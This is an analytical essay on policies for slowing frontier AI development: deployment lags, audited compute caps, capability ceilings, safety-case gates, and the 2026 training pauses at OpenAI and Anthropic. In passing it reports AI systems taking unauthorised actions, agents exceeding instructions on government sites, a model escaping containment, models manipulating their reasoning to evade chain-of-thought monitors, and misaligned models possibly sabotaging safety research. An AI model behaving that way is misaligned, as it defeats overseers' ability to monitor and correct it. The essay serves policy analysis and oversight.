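The biggest difference between drug trials and AI development is how many people control the risk. A sponsor that halts a drug trial may lose money, but a rival's trial doesn't endanger the sponsor's patients. If one AI developer pauses and another doesn't, the public may face the same risk a few months later from a less careful company.

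Air quality law has dealt with many competing companies for decades because one permit system covers all the large new sources in an area. Permits usually go to whoever applies first, so companies benefit from claiming a share of the allowed pollution increase before others do. A shared allowance for the AI frontier could start a similar rush. Giving each developer its own allowance would avoid that, but the total risk could then grow with every new developer that reached the frontier.

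## Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next

A waiting period sets a speed limit in days instead of points on a capability index. A developer that finishes training a new model may not use it to improve later models until the period ends. If each model speeds up work on the next, the rule slows every round of that feedback loop.

OpenAI's use of Astra before its release suggests how much a developer would give up by waiting. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding tool Codex, wrote that Astra had raised productivity so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months (Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). Those plans were for a developer event, so the six months don't show how much sooner OpenAI's next model will arrive. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human workday.

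Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod" for the loop in which AI automates its own development (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). However, a fixed waiting period only delays each new model's use in the research, whereas real control rods can stop a reactor completely.

### From 14 days to nine months

Under Amodei's proposed law, which Lifland quotes, nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to enhance future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement without banning the routine help that AI has given developers for years.

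Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait of its own. For that long after training each new model that advances the frontier, it won't apply the model to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to the wording reproduced in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Staff may still test the new model, use it for safety research or other work, and continue capability research with older models. The wait could become longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the 60 to 90 days itself without a guarantee that its competitors will do the same.

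In the summer, the AI Futures Project had tentatively suggested a much longer delay, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. In December 2026, that would limit developers to models that finished training by early March, ruling out Astra and Fable 5.2. Unlike Amodei's rule, which applies only to new models, this one would take away tools that researchers already use.

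elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, call such a rule a deployment lag and distinguish it from a freeze, which bars every model above a chosen capability level from AI research. Under a lag, the permitted models keep improving as time passes. Under a freeze, they don't improve until someone raises the level. A lag can also refer to capability instead of age, so that developers may use any model no more capable than the best one they had some months ago. They could then switch at once to a new model that is cheaper but no smarter.

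### A four-month loop

If a developer takes 120 days to build each model and does no work on the next one until the wait is over, each cycle grows by the full length of the wait. The table also includes shorter cycles, which faster research could make possible. The percentages show how much the number of new models per year falls.

| Cycle without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
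|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days (10% fewer) | 180 days (33% fewer) | 210 days (43% fewer) |
| 60 days | 74 days (19% fewer) | 120 days (50% fewer) | 150 days (60% fewer) |
| 30 days | 44 days (32% fewer) | 90 days (67% fewer) | 120 days (75% fewer) |

A fixed wait takes up a larger share of a shorter development cycle. A developer that cuts its own work from 120 days to 30 would normally produce models four times as often, but with a 60-day wait in each cycle, it produces them only twice as often.

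But a developer would keep working during the wait. Häggström also leaves this work out when calculating what Anthropic's experiment could achieve. If six more generations of Claude lead to a model that the company can't control, and nothing happens during the 14-day waits, the experiment delays that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström considers even this optimistic.

A better calculation assumes that the developer keeps using the previous model during the wait. Suppose each model makes research 25% faster than its predecessor, and each new model takes the same amount of research to build. The older model does as much work in 14 days as the newer one would in about 11, so a 14-day wait lengthens each cycle by about 3 days. Six generations take 443 days without any wait. Over all six, a 14-day wait adds a total of 17 days, a 60-day wait adds 70 and a 90-day wait adds 99.

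The delay is larger when each model is a bigger improvement on the last. If every model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait extends six generations from 236 days to 375, or by 59%, compared with 16% when each model adds 25% to the speed. The rule therefore slows development most when AI rapidly improves itself, which is the situation its supporters fear. AI Futures also considers this a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to make little difference.

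### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project models the loop in more detail. Its model tracks software efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. This grows at a rate equal to research effort divided by difficulty, and difficulty rises as researchers use up the easier ideas. Research effort combines human labour, AI labour and computing power for experiments. Better models supply more AI labour, which speeds up work on the next ones. A waiting period weakens this link by making the developer rely on older models.

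The project measures the delay to two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher fully automates AI research at the level of the best human researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

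Lifland gives these median delays:

| Wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for 60 to 90 days assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland calls this generous, since a law limited to "significantly greater capabilities" would not cover small updates. The figures for 14 days assume the developer keeps the wait in place throughout rapid self-improvement, which is more than Anthropic has promised.

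Gould and Bostock used the project's latest forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their results fit well with Lifland's, but both come from the same forecasting model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

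All these figures are outputs of a model, and Lifland's are medians of wide distributions. The forecast without a waiting period is also unstable. In November, Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slowed development substantially. Before METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, the most bullish of them had given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. An error in the arrival date affects the estimated delay less than an error in how much AI labour contributes to research, because the delay is the difference between two runs that share the same error in arrival date.

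Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that METR has overestimated that contribution. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and some of the speed-up then comes from the extra computing power. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's own share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's rough 80%. One formula that Tadepalli uses makes software progress proportional to

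(labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If a waiting period halved a developer's effective research labour, progress by this formula would slow by 32%.

Gould and Bostock point out that these delays are all far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain from pacing. Lifland wants a wait longer than 60 to 90 days, but still values Anthropic's 14-day experiment, partly as practice. elifland and romeo think a cap on computing power for capability research is about as good as a lag, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The cap would slow development immediately, while the lag would have more effect later.

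### Which models have to wait

A law that covers models with "significantly greater capabilities" has to specify what to compare them with. Suppose a model must wait if it scores at least 5 points higher on a capability index than the developer's previous model. A developer whose latest model scores 170 could then release models at 174, 178 and 182, and none would have to wait.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would compare each model with the last one to complete its wait. The model at 178 would then have to wait, because it is 8 points above 170. As soon as one checkpoint (a saved version of a model, from any stage of training) is substantially more capable, the rule covers its whole model family. A minimum capability level exempts harmless models, and a developer that wrongly claims an exemption faces a penalty.

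The rule also needs to define when the wait starts. If it starts when training ends, a developer might use a nearly finished version before then. In annawang's design, the developer sends an auditor a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, and the wait starts that day. Until it ends, the developer may continue training the checkpoint but may otherwise use it only for safety testing. The wait would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90. annawang decided against halting training during the wait because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would accumulate unused.

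The auditor could release one named checkpoint early, but only to deal with a specific emergency. For example, a harmful model might already be causing damage when its developer finishes a patched version that could counter it.

A developer could submit a checkpoint every week, so that the waits overlap. With a 60-day wait, it would then get a slightly better model for its research every week, but that model would always be 60 days old. How much this slows the developer depends on how far capabilities rise in 60 days. At the recent rate of 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, the model used for research would be about 5 points behind the newest one, and at twice that rate, about 10 points behind. A nine-month lag would put it 22 points behind at the recent rate.

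The wait also gives people time to test a model before it can influence its successor. A misaligned model might sabotage safety research or train the next model to share its goals, and AI Futures values a lag partly because it delays when the models doing the research can do this. Fourteen days is about as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1, and that was enough time for only a few extra tests. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to find, such as those involving swarms of agents or long tasks, and so thinks the wait may need to get longer.

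A waiting period based only on the calendar ends on schedule even if the model fails its tests. Keeping that model from helping build the next one requires a separate rule, such as a hold point.

### Safety research that also improves capabilities

AI Futures would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its lag, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. It expects most research to mix safety and capability work.

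Suppose Anthropic's staff use a new model to find scoring mistakes in reinforcement-learning environments. Fixing these makes the next model less likely to learn to cheat, but it may also make that model more capable, because its feedback is more accurate. Anthropic's 14-day rule depends on the aim of the research, so it appears to allow this project if the aim is safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead classify work by its effects. They count anything that improves capabilities at all as capability work, even if it also improves safety, so by their definition the project would have to wait. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases.

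A rule based on aims is easy to abuse, since a developer can describe almost any project as safety research. A rule based on effects is harder to get around, but it keeps the best model away from much of the work the delay is meant to make time for. AI Futures offers a compromise in which developers set aside some computing power for safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. They could use AI for safety research only on this computing power. A developer that used it for capability research would give its discoveries to its rivals. However, researchers may avoid testing their ideas on the company's real code, because they would have to publish it.

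Outside customers are another way around the rule. If the wait applies only to a developer's own use, a customer could use the new model to generate training data and sell it to the developer. A rival could also buy access and use the model for its own research. Amodei's proposed wording is broad enough to cover both cases, but enforcing it would require monitoring customers as well as developers. Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a delay that applies only inside the company requires auditors to account for the company's computing power, because a developer could otherwise break the rule on machines that nobody monitors.

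### Releasing the model first

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that no model may help build its successor until it has been in public use for at least 90 days. Patel expects that without this rule, developers will release less and less of their best work. Preparing a model for the public takes safeguards, legal work and extra training, which slow down a company racing to build the next one.

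AI Futures expects a waiting period to have some of this effect even without a release requirement. A developer that can't yet use its new model for research can still earn money by selling it, so the public would probably get new models before the developer's own AI researchers do.

One objection is that the best models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous inside the data centre where it builds its successor. This is convincing if the danger is that the model itself is misaligned, but less convincing if the danger is misuse, because a company can choose and supervise its own staff, while the public includes people who want to build weapons. Patel would let released models refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them to catch up during the 90 days.

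Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* proposes a simpler rule, that developers may use only publicly released models for internal research. From late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on the company's index. At a rate of 29 points a year, that is about two months of progress, so with the same release dates the rule would have worked much like a 60-day lag. But the rule would give Anthropic a reason to release models sooner, which would shorten the lag. Patel's requirement of 90 days of public use would prevent that. Brinton's rule sets no minimum period, and Brinton doesn't expect it to slow development enough on its own.

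## Caps on computing power for capability research

A compute cap limits how much computing power a developer may use for capability research, whichever models do the research, whereas a waiting period limits which models the developer may use. Dean and Larsen argue that anything that slows AI development must either reduce an input, such as chips or labour, or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. A regulator that can't measure capability reliably could therefore limit an input directly.

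Computing power is the obvious thing to cap because it is easier to count than good ideas. Leicht thinks such caps are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. A capped company also keeps its chips and can earn money with them. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to running models for users. A government can also apply the same percentage cap to every company. AI Futures points out that this makes it hard for the government to single out a company it dislikes, which would be easier under a rule based on expert opinions about risk.

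Laws that set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations apply that threshold to single training runs. A compute cap covers all the computing power used to make models more capable, including what goes to thousands of small experiments and the AI agents that run them.

### From a log to an audited share

The AI Futures Project's proposal of November 2026, by Dean and Larsen, has five parts:

1. **Log.** The company records every workload on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the time and the GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). Research entries also include the code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started.
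2. **Convert.** The company translates hours on different chips into hours on one reference chip, such as Nvidia's H100.
3. **Classify.** AI systems and people sort the workloads into capability work and other work. Capability work includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports these. The company also estimates how much computing power is idle.
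4. **Disclose.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It also describes around 30 of its non-capability projects, picked at random in proportion to the computing power they use.
5. **Verify.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

The conversion can change the result a great deal. Suppose a company has 1,000 old chips serving customers and 1,000 new ones doing research, and a new chip does four times as much work as an old one. Research takes 50% of the total by hours alone, but 80% after conversion.

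Lifland explains that the auditor has two jobs. It has to check that the computing power it can see goes to the claimed uses, and that the company has no computing power it can't see, because an accurate log of the known data centres is of little use if the company has another one.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false reporting carries a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a direct legal duty. They expect the prospect of liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers themselves.

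Their example isn't based on any named company:

| Use of computing power | Before | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the results | 2% | about 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The proposal cuts capability work from 66% to 20% of computing power, counting customer traffic used for training as capability work. Of the 46 points freed, 32 go to customers and only 7 to other research, so the proposal mainly moves chips from research to commercial use. That makes it easier for companies to accept, though they may have to cut prices to find enough customers.

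### A cap on the share and a cap on the amount

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 64 of them for capability research. A new rule limits that research to 15% of the developer's total computing power, which grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Years after the rule starts | Total | Capability research at 64% | Capability research at 15% | 15 units as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
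| 0 | 100 | 64 | 15 | 15% |
| 1 | 250 | 160 | 37.5 | 6% |
| 2 | 625 | 400 | 93.8 | 2.4% |

Capability research drops to less than a quarter of its previous amount on the first day and recovers to 59% of that amount after a year. It passes the previous amount after about 19 months and exceeds it by 46% by the end of the second year, while the developer complies fully throughout.

A cap on the share therefore causes one large drop, after which computing power for capability research grows as fast as before. A cap on the amount, at 15 units, would hold it there for as long as the rule lasted. In between, a regulator could let the amount grow at a chosen rate. If the total grows G-fold a year and the regulator wants capability computing power to grow only g-fold, the permitted share after t years is

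s₀(g/G)^t,

where s₀ is the share at the start. With G = 2.5 and g = 1.5, the cap goes from 15% to 9% after one year and 5.4% after two. Of these rules, only the last two limit growth, so only they work as speed limits.

The share cap may loosen over time, because a developer that moves chips to paying customers earns more and can use the money to buy more chips, 15% of which may go to capability research.

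A cap on the amount of computing power used for capability research restricts small companies less than large ones. A cap of 15 units wouldn't affect a company that has 20 units and already uses 64% of them, or 12.8 units, for this research. A cap of 15% of each company's computing power would restrict both that company and one with 100 units, but the larger company could still do five times as much research.

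### The one-year estimate

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research. This is more than double the delay that Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day waiting period.

The estimate depends on how much research slows when it has fewer chips. The formula Tadepalli uses gives computing power an exponent of 0.45. With that exponent, a cut from 64% to 15% slows software progress to 52% of its usual speed if research labour stays the same. But the cap would also reduce research labour, because it covers the chips that run AI researchers. If labour fell in the same proportion as computing power, progress would slow to 23%. The true figure is probably between the two, because the human researchers would remain.

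At those speeds, one would expect a one-year delay if the explosion were otherwise about 4 to 13 months away. This check is crude because it leaves out any acceleration along the way, but it shows that the estimate depends on when the explosion is forecast to happen without a cap. If the explosion were only a month or two away, the same cap would delay it by much less than a year.

The cap in the example can't delay anything by more than 19 months, however important chips are. By then, the developer has as much computing power for capability research as it had on the day the rule started, and it has better methods. From then on, it can do at least as well as an unrestricted developer could have done from the first day. If total computing power grew fourfold a year, the maximum delay would be under 13 months. A cap on the amount of computing power has no such limit.

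*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports part of this reasoning. In its model, the length of tasks AI can complete depends on computing power and algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments. Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of task length. A share cap leaves the growth rate of computing power unchanged after the initial drop, so in this model progress would eventually return to its old pace. However, the model rules out a self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone, which is close to what Dean and Larsen fear most.

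They don't think a year would be enough. They expect AI would most likely still take over if nothing else changed, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

### Minimum shares and a temporary halt

Three months earlier, AI Futures had suggested minimums instead of a cap. Developers would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and at least 25% on published safety research or donations to safety non-profits. That leaves at most 5% for capability research. These percentages would need adjusting in practice. If idle chips count towards the total, a company with 7% idle, as in the November example, couldn't meet both minimums even if it did no capability research.

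The group's forecasts assumed that the 25% of computing power reserved for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability research, doubling the effective allowance. The group would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5%, which would be tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the publication rules were working. Another design would allow unpublished safety research and have auditors estimate how much the company's main models would gain from it.

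AI Futures would also measure capabilities, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index and some private benchmarks, and adjust the minimums based on the results. If capabilities rose too quickly, the regulator could raise the minimums, which would correct for growth in the total. This brings back the problem of measuring the output, but in a milder form, because the regulator needs to know only whether the limit is working, and an auditor can enforce the percentages even while people dispute the scores.

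If developers must reserve 100% of their computing power for customers, capability research stops. AI Futures offers such a temporary halt as its simplest option, to last until the government has a rule that lets training resume. Any chips that customers don't need would stand idle. People could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile training data for later.

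The group admits that a constant share adds most of the extra time at fairly low levels of capability, when it is less useful. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes a similar criticism of pauses and recommends restrictions on research computing power that change over time, together with a tax on deploying more capable models. In August AI Futures thought a limit on assessed risk would be better still, if governments could run it competently. By December Lifland favoured compute caps over Amodei's preferred approach of blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

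It isn't obvious that computing power for safety research should come from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how late each capability may arrive. Taking computing power from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability, but it also keeps the developer at each dangerous level for longer and makes customers wait longer for better models.

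In the baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by at most about one more percentage point. This counts against the November example, which gives most of the freed computing power to customers. But the model's limit on delay keeps the regulator from slowing development for very long, and the size of the benefit depends on how much additional computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured.

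### Ways around the cap

Leicht considers input limits "fairly easy to game" and would follow them with safety standards and then limits on progress itself. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap gives companies a strong reason to cheat. They think stricter auditing could still hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a developer that reports using 15% under a 15% cap could be using 21%, which is two fifths more than allowed, and the same error would be a larger share of a tighter cap.

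A company could cheat by labelling capability research as something else, even though mixed projects count as capability work. Dean and Larsen think the exact boundary matters little as long as nothing classed as non-capability work produces large capability gains. The random sample of projects gives outsiders some check on mislabelling. If a tenth of the computing power in the non-capability category really went to capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If it were a fiftieth, the chance would be 45%, though fortnightly samples would almost certainly include one within a year. Whoever reads the sample would still have to recognise the project as capability work from the company's own description. Dean and Larsen warn that misclassification can happen without deliberate deception, since everyone involved would like the capability figure to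 be low.

Customer traffic is a loophole in a compute cap, as it is in a waiting period. In August, AI Futures wanted companies to stop buying AI-generated data from outside and stop training on customer traffic. The November proposal allows training on customer traffic but counts the traffic as capability work. Under some customers' contracts, the company keeps no transcripts, so the log records how much they used a model but not what for. An auditor would struggle to tell such a customer from an outside firm doing the developer's research. Dean and Larsen want companies to state in their reports that they do no research on outside computing power.

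A developer can comply with the cap and still increase its capabilities by using better algorithms. The conversion to a common chip corrects for faster hardware, but not for methods that get more from the same hardware. Suppose a developer stays at 15 units, and better methods triple what each unit achieves every year. After 16 months it gets as much from 15 units as it originally got from 64. Lifland replies that a cap also slows the search for better methods, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the cap halved the pace of improvement, the same gain would take 32 months. Delaying only large training runs would not slow the search in this way.

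The cap still creates an overhang, but of computing power instead of unused methods. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that companies could move their chips back to capability research, causing a spike in progress. If the regulator in the example lifted the 15% cap after two years, the developer could go from 94 units to 400 almost immediately. A regulator that wants to avoid this jump has to raise the cap in steps and decide in advance what each step depends on.

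## Ceilings on capability that rise by date or by safety milestone

A regulator could set a ceiling on the capability of models, rather than restrict chips, and raise it over time. No developer may build a model above the ceiling. The ceiling can rise on set dates, which limits how much capability developers may gain in each period, or it can rise when someone reaches a safety milestone, such as a monitoring system that works on the next generation of models.

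Suppose the ceiling is at 60 on the earlier 0-to-100 scale, and everyone expects the safeguards for models at 70 to take six months. A ceiling set by date rises to 70 after six months. If the safeguards take ten months, developers can spend four months building models that the safeguards don't cover. If they take three, developers wait three months longer than necessary. A ceiling tied to the safeguards rises when they are ready, but someone has to decide whether they are good enough, which a date doesn't require. A rule can also require both the date and the milestone, so that the ceiling rises after ten months in the slow case and after six in the fast one.

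A ceiling that rises by date also needs a rule on whether companies can carry over increases they don't use. If the ceiling rises 5 points a quarter, a company that makes no progress for a year can then gain 20 points at once. Limiting each company to 5 points above its own level at the start of the quarter prevents this, but gives every company a reason to use its full allowance before the quarter ends.

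### A speed the developer declares for itself

In March 2025 Forethought proposed that a developer's safety policy state how fast the company could safely improve its capabilities with its current processes, and commit the company not to go faster. If capabilities improve too fast, the rest of the policy can stop working. Outside overseers have to approve important decisions more quickly. Staff have less time to explore a new model and notice risks that nobody is testing for. If the company breaks its own policy, whistleblowers may not have time to speak up.

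Forethought leaves the calculation to the developer, who could use the buffer rule described earlier. A company whose buffer, tests and response lag allow 14 points a year would write that rate into its policy.

The commitment is also meant to reassure rivals. A company that fears a competitor could suddenly pull far ahead has a reason to rush, and a clear public limit would remove some of that fear. Forethought allows an exception, however, if keeping the promise would make the developer fall behind "a demonstrably less cautious competitor". The developer may also adopt a new policy with a higher limit. Some exception is probably unavoidable in a voluntary promise, but two leading companies may each consider the other less cautious. In that case neither limit holds, and Forethought names nobody to settle the dispute.

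Forethought gives the speed commitment lower priority than some other measures, which amount to a milestone rule. If Forethought's early-warning sign appears, a doubling of software progress plausibly due to AI, the developer should pause unless it has:

- security that can withstand a well-resourced state and the company's own best AIs;
- alignment, containment and monitoring good enough to keep misaligned AIs from corrupting the development of their successors;
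- a responsible outside organisation that signs off on high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

Forethought treats a doubled pace only as a warning sign of the real danger, a tripled pace. At triple the pace, a developer that used to halve the computation needed for a given result every year would cut it to an eighth in a year. By METR's estimate, Anthropic is close to the warning sign, although METR's baseline is 2024 and 2025 instead of 2020 to 2023.

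Leicht puts limits on progress itself last. This order makes practical sense because, unlike a cap on chips, a dated ceiling can't start until people agree on a scale of capability.

### Pachocki's common limits

The best-known milestone proposal is the set of "common limits" in Pachocki's November essay. An industry standard would set a first limit and specify what developers must achieve in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour before anyone exceeds it, with further limits to follow. "We must establish a stopping point," Pachocki later told MIT Technology Review, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

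Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the systems that read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki 2026), an earlier essay, explains why a successor is needed. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what its models write in their reasoning, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything there. This is getting harder. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that also have access to the model's internal activity, but expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

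Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. The company's unreleased November model is at 0.732. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. Companies that want the first limit in place before the loss reaches that range would have to agree on it by about February 2027. They would also need a common unit, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

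A ceiling of this kind might also block the safety research meant to raise it. Pachocki says that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has usually been tied to general AI progress. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only once models could reason in writing. If the next monitoring method requires smarter models than the ceiling allows, researchers can't develop it. This risk seems modest for a limit at 0.70, which would still allow models well beyond GPT-6.2 Astra, but it grows if the ceiling stays there for years.

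Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need capable, aligned AI to secure computer systems against other AI. Even so, *An Alien Mind* concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### Letting outside assessors decide

The release condition can be broader than one milestone. Pachocki wants the companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory safety bars, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Developers would build safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Under safety-case-based pacing, the scheme that Westover criticises, outside auditors decide whether such a case is good enough.

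Alternatively, assessors could estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and the ceiling would rise only if the estimate was below a fixed maximum.

The case for such gates is that time alone doesn't make a model safe. A gate opens when the developer has done the safety work, so the developer has a commercial reason to do it early. Assessors can also consider dangers that no index measures. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei favours gates on both training and deployment.

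Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to make unprincipled judgements in confusing and controversial cases, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 despite finding the company's evidence inadequate, which shows that an auditor's verdict can depend little on the developer's own argument.

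A company can get an unsafe model approved by resubmitting its case, even if no auditor behaves badly. Suppose auditors wrongly accept the case for an unsafe model 20% of the time. If each review is independent, a company that keeps revising and resubmitting its argument has a 67% chance of approval within five attempts. Real reviews wouldn't be independent, since auditors remember their earlier objections, but a company that could choose new auditors each time would have a chance closer to 67%.

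A maximum risk has a similar weakness to a safety case, although it looks more exact. If three assessors put the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, their median is 1% and their average is 3.7%. With a maximum of 2%, the model would pass if the median is used but fail if the average is used. Unless the rule specifies how to combine the estimates, whoever chooses the method afterwards can decide whether the model passes.

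Another of Westover's objections would hold even if auditors never made a mistake. Westover imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would do direct harm. A company that followed these predictions could still have its models stolen. It would also have less reason to release models or to run them on tasks where they might misbehave, such as hacking tests, so people might underestimate what the best AI can do.

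That criticism applies to gates at deployment, but a regulator can put the gate earlier. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment, including security, each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step. Lifland expects contested judgement calls and "many huge problems" but supports giving the government this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public interest against their own. A gate before training makes the auditors' work harder, though, because they have to assess a model that doesn't exist yet.

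Westover proposes imposing blunt restrictions first, such as a six-month lag before new models can help with AI research or a limit on the computing power for that research, and developing a science of risk assessment meanwhile. Two lesser arguments for starting with blunt restrictions are that auditors might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, and that they might hold a careful developer back so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

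Larsen and colleagues think a limit on perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it uses a concrete number. In Pachocki's scheme, however, the number determines only where developers must stop. The milestone determines whether they may continue, so a vague milestone would bring back most of the problems Westover describes.

### The pauses of 2026

No developer has yet adopted a ceiling with published steps, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped parts of their work and named conditions for resuming.

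| Developer and period | What stopped | Stated condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | The company's confidence that it has additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment |
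| Anthropic, since November | General release of new advanced models | Safety measures that keep up with development |

Anthropic had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In mid-August, about two weeks before it disclosed this, the company had said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

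OpenAI's September pause became public on the 25th or 26th, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites in the summer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked the pause to a separate incident on 20 September. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief notes that they named no outside verifier.

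Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on the same day. Anthropic had decided that it needed better alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No incident prompted the delay, according to a passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The rule therefore combines an earliest date with a milestone, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has reached the milestone.

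During the delay, Anthropic kept its existing models available and continued its research and development. But *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and related projects. That could matter more than the delay itself, because it takes people away from capability research and lets more people use the extra time for safety research.

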